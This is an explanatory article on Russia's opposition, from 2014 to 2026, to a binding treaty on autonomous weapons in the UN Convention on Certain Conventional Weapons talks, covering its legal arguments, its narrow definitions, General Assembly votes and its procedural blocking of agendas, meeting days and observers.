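# Russia's opposition to binding limits on autonomous weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

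## The Convention, its expert group and the consensus rule

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Israel's Harpy, a small drone with an explosive warhead, is a long-standing example. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar signal and then dives into the source. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but no person chooses the particular radar it attacks.

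Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether autonomous weapons need new international rules. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a decision by objecting. Russia has opposed a new treaty throughout. It is harder to say how far Russia is responsible for the lack of one, because other military powers also resist a treaty and any of them could block it under the consensus rule.

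UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but for most of the talks states had no agreed definition of it. Boulanin, in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, prefers to drop the word "lethal" because lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon, not on its design. The states in the talks did not accept a common text on what the term covers until September 2026, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). According to a Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the people who plan or carry out the attack fix the specific target and time.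 A cruise missile sent to set coordinates would presumably be excluded.

### A framework with protocols

The Convention's main text contains only general provisions. The restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The parties can add a protocol without renegotiating the rest of the treaty. The blinding-laser protocol of 1995 is the usual precedent in debates on autonomous weapons, because states agreed on it before any army had used such a laser in war.

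Each protocol binds only the states that join it. According to 日本時事新聞, the Convention has 128 parties, while the laser protocol had 111 in May 2026. Russia could therefore stay outside a protocol on autonomous weapons and have no obligations under it. Its objection matters earlier, when the parties decide whether to negotiate a protocol, and it affects every other state that wants one.

The parties take such decisions at their annual meeting or at a review conference, a larger gathering held about every five years. Either can set up a working body and give it a mandate, which sets out what the body is to do, for how many days and by when.

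### From informal talks to the 2023 mandate

The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013 and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations. UN documents describe it as "open-ended", meaning that any party to the Convention may take part. Boulanin writes that the underlying policy question from the beginning was whether the risks of these weapons warrant new binding rules, such as a further protocol.

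In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, its most substantial agreed text for several years. They affirm that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies in full to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding and do not specify what human responsibility requires in practice, such as whether a commander must be able to call off an attack once it has begun.

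The next mandate came from the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Many delegations had hoped the conference would produce a political commitment on regulation, but the expert group had failed that year to agree on a substantive report, and the conference mostly renewed the previous mandate. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces the mandate, which told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In doing so, it was to look at the Convention's earlier protocols as a possible model, but also at "other options" for setting rules and guiding practice. Supporters of a treaty could point to the mention of protocols, and opponents to the "other options". The 2022 annual meeting changed little except to tell the group to "intensify" its consideration of proposals.

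The annual meeting of November 2023 went further. Under the mandate in the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), the group was to formulate, again by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In diplomacy, an instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of practice, and the mandate left that choice open. Because it covered only "elements", the group had no authority to negotiate a finished text. The mandate also included "other possible measures", which left room for an outcome with no instrument at all.

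This vagueness made agreement possible, because states that wanted a protocol could work on the elements as though they were draft articles, while states that wanted none could take part without conceding anything about legal form. The group had ten days of meetings a year and was to finish its work "preferably before the end of 2025", then report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

From 2024 the group's Dutch chair developed the elements in a "rolling text", a draft revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That is over half of the Convention's parties, which would be enough under majority rule. The mandate that followed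 in November 2026 again does not prejudge the nature of the instrument, and AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to Russian opposition.

### How a session starts

Consensus in these meetings means that no state objects, even if some have not expressly agreed. The parties sometimes apply the same principle in writing through a "silence procedure", in which a proposal goes to all of them and stands if nobody objects before a deadline. They chose the expert group's chair for 2022 this way.

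At the start of a session, the chair proposes the agenda, which fixes the subjects delegations may discuss. The group then confirms its rules of procedure, which govern who may attend and speak, among other things. Next it decides the organisation of work, which divides the available time among the subjects. In the programme for July 2022, the discussion of proposals on autonomous weapons was item five.

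Each of these steps needs consensus because the mandate requires the group to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", and settling the agenda is part of its work. If a state objects, the chair cannot call a vote. The chair can only look for wording the objector will accept, persuade it to drop its objection, or find a way to work without the decision.

An early objection matters because meeting time is limited. The July 2022 programme had two three-hour meetings a day, and at that rate ten days a year come to about 60 hours. A morning spent on the agenda takes up a twentieth of the year's meeting time.

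A meeting can still reach agreement when one of these opening steps fails. In November 2023 the parties adopted their agenda but could not confirm their rules of procedure. They held only two plenary meetings in three days, but still agreed on the 2023 mandate. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November 2026 review conference in a dispute over observers' rights. That conference ended without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure, but it still produced a final document. The opening steps therefore matter mainly because objections to them can use up time and bargaining power, and less as legal preconditions.

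A chair can also get around a blocked opening by making the meeting informal. The expert group's March 2022 session began less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and after two days delegations were still arguing over whether and how to proceed. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico, turned the remaining three days into an informal meeting. The normal rules do not govern informal meetings, so delegations could then discuss the written proposals.

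Meeting informally had disadvantages. A formal meeting normally has a webcast and interpretation into the UN's official languages, and it admits observers, such as the European Union, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups, who participate without a say in decisions. An informal meeting may lack all of this. It also can't take decisions, so the group had to wait for its formal session in July to adopt a report. Informal meetings are not necessarily a sign of trouble. Damico also arranged six days of them between the two sessions of 2022, in preparation.

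### What states want

In its 2022 report, the expert group listed proposals ranging from a binding instrument under the Convention to the view that states need no further legal measures. The list mixes the content of any new rules with their legal force, and a state's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

More states have declared support for a binding instrument than for any other option. In 2022 Argentina and ten other states, most of them Latin American, submitted a text titled "Draft Protocol VI", which would make it the next in the Convention's series. Chile and Mexico proposed elements of a treaty, and Venezuela called for one on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries. In November 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate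 Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also urged the parties towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

Guterres's phrase echoes the two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden put forward a joint paper along these lines, and China submitted its own. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and weapons that target people. In Boulanin's assessment, most states could by 2022 accept two tiers as a way forward. They agreed less on what the tiers should contain. Some wanted only to spell out limits that humanitarian law already sets, while others wanted to add new ones on ethical or human rights grounds.

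The United States is the leading advocate of a non-binding text. In 2022 it proposed principles and good practices with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and its head of delegation argued that "form should follow function", meaning states should agree on the substance before choosing a legal form. By November 2026 it had settled on a non-binding form. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued in a working paper that states can revise a non-binding text as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on these weapons.

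That last argument is close to Russia's. Russia is the most prominent backer of the remaining option, which is to take no further legal measures. Boulanin groups its 2022 paper with the British and US-led ones because all three rest on the premise that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In practice, the governments differed in what they would let the group put in writing. American delegates said in 2022 that their proposal and the two-tier approach were not necessarily incompatible. Russia, along with Cuba and to some extent India, remained critical of most of the chair's draft report, and the group adopted it only after removing most of the substance.

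### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly in New York decides by majority vote. Each autumn its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, votes on draft resolutions, and the Assembly later votes on them again in plenary. There has been a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The figures below give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

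| Year | First Committee | Plenary | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia (committee) |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 in favour | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (plenary) |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States (committee) |

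The committee tallies come from *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and from 日本時事新聞 for the vote of 29 October 2026. The plenary figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, and those for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Plenary and committee figures are not directly comparable because some delegations attend only one of the two votes.

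The UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have become more demanding without losing support. In 2023 the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views, and in 2024 it arranged talks in New York open to all UN members. The 2025 resolution called on the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 draft called on them to move to negotiations, and it received seven more votes in committee than the 2025 text had.

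The group of states voting against has changed. India voted against in 2023 but not in 2025 or 2026. The United States did not vote against in 2023 but had joined the opponents by 2025. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026, although its own paper in Geneva favours two tiers. Russia and Belarus have voted against every year. Russia's votes are consistent with its position that existing law is enough.

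Russia has voted against resolutions on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, but it has not stopped any of them. However, the Assembly can only urge the Convention's parties to negotiate. Those parties decide the expert group's mandate in Geneva, and they need Russia's consent to do so.

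## Russia's arguments: existing law is enough and definitions come first

Russia has explained why it withholds that consent in papers and statements since 2017. The fullest account is the Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), submitted three months before the Sixth Review Conference. In it, Russia opposes both a binding instrument and a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons. It considers even discussing rules of conduct premature, and would rather have the expert group analyse how existing law applies.

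Russia has repeated much of this wording almost unchanged, sometimes whole sentences, so its changes are easy to spot. Several of them hardened its position.

### Whether existing law suffices

Russia argues that humanitarian law's three main rules for attacks cover every weapon, including autonomous ones, and need no adaptation. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. The United States and Israel also hold that existing law is sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

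The expert group agreed in 2019 that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, though states dispute whether it gives enough guidance. A commander who orders a strike on a known building can weigh the civilians nearby against the value of the target, while one who sends an autonomous weapon to search an area for several hours doesn't know what it will attack or who will be standing there. The law still requires that commander to judge proportionality, but it doesn't limit the size of the area or the length of the search.

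The ICRC (2022) has called on states to adopt binding rules. Portugal told the expert group in September 2026 that the legal and ethical framework for military AI was lacking or not clear enough, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). In the same speech, Portugal stressed that the group was not negotiating a treaty, so a state can see a gap in the law without asking the group to negotiate one.

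The Convention's own history also weakens Russia's argument. General humanitarian law already applied to blinding lasers when states wrote a protocol on them. Russia conceded in a November 2017 statement that states had banned weapons preventively before. But it argued, in a passage quoted in Thubron's *Russia says an international ban won't prevent it building killer robots*, that autonomous weapons are a much wider and more complex class that people understand only roughly. That is a good reason to make a treaty narrow, but a weaker reason to have no treaty.

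In a June 2026 paper on military AI, Russia came close to conceding the need for more guidance. It wrote that a "unified and clear understanding" of how existing rules work in practice is a precondition for states to meet their obligations. If so, someone has to work out that understanding and write it down, which a non-binding text could do. The United Kingdom's *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022) proposed a text on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Russia's argument is therefore stronger as a case against a treaty than as a case against any common text.

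Russia submitted a paper on the application of international law in 2022, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists among that year's proposals. *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, says that every other detailed proposal included prohibitions. If that is right, Russia differed on prohibitions even from the governments that shared its view of the law.

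### Weapon reviews and public conscience

Russia relies most on the safeguard in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The Russian Federation's *Потенциальные возможности и ограничения военного применения смертоносных автономных систем вооружений* (2019) describes a national system that checks weapons at every stage of development and again in service. Russia has consistently rejected a common review procedure as unnecessary.

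In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the Russian Federation acknowledged that Article 36 does not specify how to conduct a review and does not oblige states to publish the results or inform anyone. It was willing to exchange good practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and trade secrets. Russia regards this flexibility as an advantage, but it also means other governments cannot check how strict a review was or whether it took place. Reviewers can also only measure a weapon against existing rules, and if those rules are unclear about autonomy, a review will not clarify them.

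Article 36 also binds only the parties to Additional Protocol I, which the United States has never ratified. To address this, Russia proposes that more states join the protocol and that existing parties withdraw their reservations. More governments would then have to carry out reviews, though each would still use its own method.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons appeal instead to the Martens clause, a principle from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause protects people in war under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The yearbook GISWatch quotes the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, as arguing that fully autonomous weapons meet neither standard. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, explains the underlying worry that a machine has no empathy,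 so having it calculate who lives and dies may violate human dignity.

Russia argues that humanity, conscience and human rights cannot be the "sole sufficient condition" for banning a weapon. Supporters of a treaty could accept that, because they also argue that some of these weapons are unpredictable and that it may be hard to hold anyone responsible for what the weapons do. By June 2026 Russia had gone further and called it counterproductive to bring ethics and human rights law into talks on military AI. The earlier claim doesn't support this, because a consideration that cannot justify a ban alone may still count alongside others.

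Gerald Mako's *No New Rules Needed* (Lieber Institute, 2026) lists the Martens clause among the existing rules that Russia considers sufficient. The clause invokes humanity and public conscience, so Russia can hardly rely on it to show that a treaty is unnecessary while treating those principles as irrelevant to the discussion.

### Human error and human control

Russia also argued in 2021 that autonomous weapons can reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental or physical state, or "ethical, religious or moral values". It considered these values only as a source of harm. They may lead an operator to carry out an unlawful attack, for instance out of hatred for a group, but they may also lead the operator to refuse one.

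The Russian Federation's *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018) uses the example of a guided bomb, which is more accurate than an unguided one and so endangers fewer civilians. The comparison is fair, but it does not show that a machine would choose targets better, because guidance helps a weapon reach a target that a person has chosen.

Mako tests the claim against the war in Ukraine and finds that Russia's use of drones has weakened compliance with the law. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 percent increase in casualties from the year before. Because many of these drones have a pilot who watches through a camera and steers until impact, the figures are weak evidence of whether autonomous weapons would make more or fewer mistakes than people. They are stronger evidence against Russia's trust in human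 oversight as a safeguard. According to Mako, Russian pilots had real-time control over drones guided by fibre-optic cable and used them to attack civilians deliberately.

Russia agrees that people must keep control over autonomous weapons. Its 2024 submission lists ways to do this, such as limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, testing the weapon in realistic conditions, and being able to deactivate it. Each state would choose its own methods. Russia also says the control system should allow for intervention by an operator "or the upper-level control system". It does not say that this higher system must include a person, so on a literal reading a state could meet the condition even if nobody could call off an attack.

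Many supporters of regulation want a common standard, which they often call "meaningful human control". In 2017 Russia accepted that the concept might be useful. A year later it doubted that anyone could develop criteria for it, and by 2021 it was describing the term as unrelated to law and likely to politicise the talks. Russia is right that the phrase has no settled legal meaning, but humanitarian law already relies on terms that call for judgement, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Russia itself wrote in 2018 of a "due level" of human control.

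In a 2025 submission on military AI, Russia added "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" to the terms it considers unacceptable. Yet the same document recommends greater reliability as a means of human control. Perhaps Russia accepts reliability as an engineering aim and objects to it only as a legal standard. Either way, the practical disagreement is narrower than the dispute over words suggests. The joint European paper of 2022 proposed regulating autonomous weapons through human responsibility, "appropriate human control" and measures to reduce risk, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that reports on the talks. Russia recommends several similar measures but objects to other states having a say in whether it has done enough.

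### What counts as an autonomous weapon

When Russia first insisted on a definition, many other states wanted one too. Reaching Critical Will reported that in November 2017 Argentina asked for a precise definition and Italy called it a central step. Israel thought defining the weapons was too difficult for the moment. Finland suggested that states agree on the weapons' "critical functions", which in this debate means selecting and attacking targets.

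Russia set out its criteria for a definition of autonomous weapons in 2018. The definition should describe the types of weapon it covers and the conditions of their production, testing and use. It should allow for future developments and be one that scientists, engineers, technicians, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists can all share. It should not rest only on the critical functions, hamper civilian research, or divide weapons into "good" and "bad" to suit the politics of some states. Russia repeated nearly all of this in 2024.

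The criteria are hard to meet together. A definition has to be concrete enough to describe types of weapon but also cover weapons that nobody has designed yet. Six professions must also share one understanding of it, so a reluctant government can always say that the work isn't finished.

Russia said it rejects the critical functions as a test because they would cover highly automated weapons that armies already use. It wants the talks to cover only fully autonomous systems, and it opposes any discussion of drones. Its own definition has become narrower. The defence ministry's version, which Russia quoted in 2018, covered unmanned equipment that works autonomously, by remote control or by a mixture of both. In 2019 Russia proposed to count only equipment that works "without any involvement of the operator". Both versions leave out munitions.

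The effect is clearest with loitering munitions, which include the Harpy. Suppose an operator launches one towards a stretch of road and sets it to look for armoured vehicles. It circles for half an hour until its software matches a camera image to a stored profile, then dives and explodes without anyone having chosen that particular vehicle or approved the attack.

Russia's 2024 definition requires an autonomous weapon to be unmanned, to be "other than ordnance" and to operate without any involvement of the operator. The Russian text of 2019 uses *боеприпасы*, the ordinary word for munitions. The weapon in the example is unmanned, but it is a munition because it destroys itself in the attack. An operator also launched it and chose the area and type of target. Russia might reply that only involvement after launch counts, but the exclusion of munitions would still keep the weapon outside the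 talks. The ministry's 2018 notes are less clear. They exclude mines, unguided munitions and munitions under an operator's control, and this weapon is none of those.

The ICRC's definition leads to the opposite result. It covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions, according to *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (Cottier, 2022). The loitering munition qualifies because it selects and attacks the vehicle without human intervention. A human launch does not exclude it, because every autonomous weapon needs someone to activate it. If the munition instead sent back video and waited for a pilot to confirm the target, it would fall outside both definitions. The two sides therefore disagree about weapons that already exist, which a treaty would affect soonest.

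Russia's definition may cover no weapons at all. A reusable ground robot that carries a gun and picks its own targets isn't a munition, but someone still has to give it a mission and send it out, which is a form of involvement. Russia wrote in 2018 that no autonomous system, however advanced, can perform its functions "without a human behind it". Taken literally, that sentence means no system can meet the definition.

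The text that states accepted in September 2026 appears to cover loitering munitions, since nobody chooses their specific targets in advance. Russia did not block the text, but in November it still objected to the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By then, the lack of a definition could no longer explain Russia's opposition.

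### Weapons that do not exist yet

In its November 2017 statement, Russia called the lack of "working samples" of autonomous weapons the main problem in the discussion. Paul Scharre, an American specialist on such weapons, pointed out in Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* that Russian companies were claiming to develop them while Russia said they did not exist. Four years later, Russia defended existing systems "with a high degree of autonomy" and argued that their autonomy helps them comply with the law.

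These two positions are compatible if one accepts Russia's distinction between highly automated weapons, which armies use, and fully autonomous ones, which they do not. But Russia does not keep to that distinction when it describes the weapons' benefits. In 2019 it wrote that "potential" autonomous weapons could be more effective than human operators. In 2024 it called this "common knowledge", although its definition still covered only fully autonomous systems. Nobody can have observed such benefits if there are no working samples. If the evidence comes from weapons already in service, those weapons and their risks are relevant to the talks.

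Paragraph 14 of the 2021 paper is also awkward for Russia because it grants that limiting an autonomous weapon's tasks, targets, duration and area of use could make the weapon more predictable and so promote compliance with the law. Supporters of the two-tier approach could put the same limits in their second tier. Russia can still consistently oppose a treaty, because a measure may be useful without being compulsory, but it cannot also claim that common limits would have no legal purpose. In 2024 Russia listed most of these limits as means of human control and left the choice to each state.

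### The choice of forum

Russia wants discussion of autonomous weapons to stay in the Convention's expert group. In November 2024 it voted against that year's General Assembly resolution on the subject and explained why in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). It said that the sponsors were trying to start a parallel process in New York that would undermine the talks in Geneva, and that all the key developers of the technology already take part in those talks. It also objected to deadlines.

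The worry about parallel talks has some basis. A treaty from another forum would not bind military powers that did not join it, and according to Mako the United States has also warned against splitting the discussion. But more than 60 UN members are outside the Convention, and they can attend the expert group but have no say in its decisions.

Russia's praise for the Convention would be more persuasive if Russia were willing to use it for negotiation. In the same month as the vote, the Russian Federation (2024) offered to continue in the expert group under a "discussion mandate" and by consensus. Russia does not object to wider membership as such. In its June 2026 paper on military AI in general, it favours the UN Disarmament Commission, a body of all UN members that makes recommendations. It rejects the Conference on Disarmament, which exists to negotiate treaties, as already deadlocked,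 and a new working group as too expensive. These reasons may be sincere, but the forums Russia prefers are the least likely to produce an obligation.

### Explanations of the position

The simplest explanation for Russia's opposition is that it wants the weapons. The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018) cites a report in the newspaper *Kommersant* that Russia was interested in using them to fight terrorists and limit casualties. Russia's 2019 paper lists destroying military facilities as a possible use. Defense One describes a defence ministry programme for military robots that began in 2014 and at least ten research centres working on autonomy in warfare. Russia says it adopted a policy concept in 2022 for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI.

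This is good evidence of a motive, but Russia might also gain from binding limits. Analysts generally place it behind the United States and China in AI, and limits could slow those rivals. Russia may oppose limits anyway because it doubts its rivals would keep to them, or because it cares more about the weapons it can field now.

Scholars have also pointed to Russia's view of itself as a great power, entitled to equal treatment and free from rules that others write. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of the Russian military, similarly told Defense One in 2017 that Russia presents sovereign freedom of action as the basis of a world order that the United States does not lead. Russia's papers often use such language. In June 2026, Russia described the concept of "responsible" military AI as a way for certain countries to preserve their lead and hold back "undesirable" ones. This self-image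 would help to explain why Russia disputes phrases such as "meaningful human control" while recommending many of the measures that others include under it.

However, a government with purely military motives might use the same language, because it sounds better than a wish to keep its options open. The United States and Israel also oppose a treaty, and resentment of American leadership can't be their reason. Military interest therefore explains more of the shared position, while identity may explain how Russia argues for it. Bendett also said the Russians were truly uncertain how AI would perform in battle. That was more plausible in 2017 than after years of drone warfare in Ukraine.

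Although Russia opposes binding limits on autonomous weapons, its Permanent Mission to the United Nations has called for a binding convention on information security. The mission complained that a few states want to "keep their hands free" while most want a treaty. Russia also argues that humanitarian law cannot simply carry over to cyberspace. Whether Russia considers existing law sufficient seems to depend on who proposes the new rules and whose weapons they would restrict.

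## Procedural objections and lost meeting time, 2021–2024

Before the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the expert group's Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed that states record their progress in a political declaration. The group would then get a mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems". According to Laura Bruun's chapter on 2021 in the SIPRI yearbook, most delegations engaged constructively with this plan, though India, Turkey and the United States called the draft declaration premature. A few delegations, most notably Russia, rejected the plan entirely and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate unchanged.

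The conference changed the old mandate only slightly, so Russia got most of what it wanted. Sixteen states, including Brazil, Germany, Mexico and South Africa, responded with a joint statement condemning the abuse of consensus. The statement did not name Russia, but Boulanin believes it was aimed at Russia. In *Geneva*, Amnesty International UK blamed American opposition too, which is fair for the declaration. In Bruun's account, Russia was the main opponent on the mandate.

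Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that Russia and Cuba blocked an Irish proposal for informal consultations on incendiary weapons at the same conference, so Russia's resistance extended beyond autonomous weapons.

The expert group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any earlier year, but the conference gave it ten days for 2022. Between 2022 and 2024, Russia objected to the agenda, to a return to 20 days and to the role of observers.

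### The agenda in March 2022

When the group met on 7 March 2022, most delegations condemned the invasion of Ukraine in their opening statements. Russia responded and called on the group to postpone the session, arguing, among other things, that it faced discrimination because Western sanctions prevented some of its experts from flying directly from Moscow to Geneva. It then withheld its agreement to the agenda, which held up the whole session.

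Other delegations rejected the complaint, according to *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* (Acheson, 2022), a report for Reaching Critical Will, which favours a treaty. Germany said that Ukraine was the victim and that the sanctions were a consequence of Russia's war. It added that the journey had become less convenient but was still possible, so Russia had chosen not to send anyone from Moscow. Switzerland said it had no travel restrictions that would keep Russian officials out. The United Kingdom pointed out that pandemic rules had kept it and a few other states away from the review conference three months earlier, and that those states had not held up the meeting.

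Russia's complaint had some basis, because its experts did face a longer journey. But Russia sent a full delegation in July, when the sanctions were still in force, which supports Germany's view that the experts could have come in March.

After two days the chair, Flávio Soares Damico, moved the session into informal mode. The campaign coalition asked him to keep the webcast running, and he agreed, but Russia blocked it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Discussions at UN on Autonomous Weapon Systems Blocked by Russia* (2022). Russia had complained of unequal access, but blocking the webcast meant that people who could not travel to Geneva, including officials in other capitals, could no longer follow the talks.

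Delegations still used the three informal days to discuss the US-led principles, the British proposal on humanitarian law and a "roadmap" towards a protocol, which ten states had submitted during the session. The proposals were so new that most delegations only asked questions and gave first reactions. Russia said little except to answer remarks about Ukraine.

The dispute resumed in July, when the group had to describe the March session in its report. In *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum*, Acheson (2022) writes that Russia wanted the report to state that nobody had objected to meeting informally, and to count only 25 and 26 July as substantive discussion. Russia also objected when the United States suggested explaining that Russia had blocked the agenda. The United Nations report records that the group met informally from 9 to 11 March, without explaining why or identifying who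 had held up the session. It mentions discussion of the proposals only on 25 and 26 July, as Russia wanted. The missing information comes from campaigners' accounts, and Boulanin's independent account agrees with them on the main facts.

### Ten days or twenty

In July 2022, most participants wanted the group to meet for 20 days in 2023. Russia insisted on ten, according to *Road to nowhere* (Acheson 2022), and the group left the decision to the annual meeting in November.

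At that meeting, states' preferences ranged from 10 to 20 days, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*. Supporters of 20 said the group needed the time to reach agreement. The formal meeting ended at 6 p.m. on the last day without a decision, and the parties settled on 10 after several more hours of informal talks. Acheson (2022), in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, concludes that Russia got its way. Other states may also have wanted 10 days, since the campaign's account refers to "those seeking 10", but neither account names any.

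Neither account gives Russia's reason, which may have been cost. Moyes (2022), in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely*, puts the cost of the meetings at over $300,000, and the Russian Federation stressed in a 2024 paper that the Convention may spend money only with the parties' approval. But ten days also suited a government that saw no need for new rules. Without a decision, the group would have had no dates for 2023, which would have hurt treaty supporters more than Russia.

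The parties kept the limit in November 2023, giving the group ten days of meetings a year. *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox* (Acheson 2023) had predicted this in May, arguing that Russia would not allow more.

### Whether observers may attend and speak

Russia first objected to observers attending late-night meetings, and by 2024 it wanted to limit their participation in formal ones. On the last evening of the July 2022 session, the interpreters' time ran out and the expert group moved to a room without a webcast. Russia said that the meeting was now informal and that campaign groups had to leave. Acheson replied that campaign groups had attended similar late meetings when the expert group negotiated its 2018 and 2019 reports. States including Canada, Pakistan, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States defended the campaign groups, and Damico let them stay. India had backed Russia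 on the issue earlier that week.

Russia tried again at the annual meeting in November. This time the chair, a Polish ambassador, asked the campaigners to leave, and they were absent while states decided the number of meeting days.

A draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) shows that the group adopted its agenda and confirmed its rules on the first day. Problems began in May, when the group turned to its conclusions. Stop Killer Robots' *Convention on Conventional Weapons runs out of road* (2023) reports that Russia interrupted the European Union several times and that the EU was ultimately unable to speak. Campaigners and the Red Cross could not comment on the text. On Thursday evening the chair, Damico, invited a small group of states to negotiate in private. On Friday evening Russia again asked for the observers'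 removal, and Damico, who had refused ten months earlier, agreed. The states finished at about one in the morning.

The coalition also describes all of Friday as informal and unrecorded, which is doubtful. UN Web TV's *9th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) is a recording of almost three hours, and UN Web TV's entry for the tenth meeting is just as long. At two meetings a day, these would be the Friday morning and afternoon sessions, though the cameras may have filmed a suspended meeting for part of that time. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023) also says that the meeting ejected observers at Russia's insistence. Article 36 is a campaign group in the same coalition, so its account is not independent.

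At the annual meeting in November 2023, Russia demanded that observers speak only in informal mode, even during the day's regular sessions. At least 22 states opposed this, according to *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023). The chair, Federico Villegas of Argentina, offered several compromises over a full day, but Russia accepted none. Australia also submitted a paper for 56 states, "Value of Observers to the Work of the Convention" (UNODA, 2023). Varella and Acheson write that the whole meeting was informal because the rules had not been confirmed, though the United Nations report counts two plenary meetings. On the last day observers had to leave the room and could not follow the talks on the expert group's new mandate, some of which ran late.

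Russia explained its reasoning the following month at a meeting on biological weapons. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, it wanted that meeting's rules "applied as written", and they provide for observers to attend but do not mention oral statements. Russia also complained that a NATO statement in 2022 had broken with past practice. None of the delegations that replied agreed with Russia's reading of the rules. The argument has a basis in the text, but Russia's use of it at a biological weapons meeting shows that its campaign against observers was not specific to autonomous weapons.

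In November 2024 Russia set out detailed terms for the participation of non-governmental observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Under these terms, observers could attend official plenary meetings and submit papers. Each could speak once, informally, after states had finished discussing every substantive item, and "only in a nonpoliticized manner". Russia argued that the rules' chapter on observers was very vague and that some observers had made political statements in the past.

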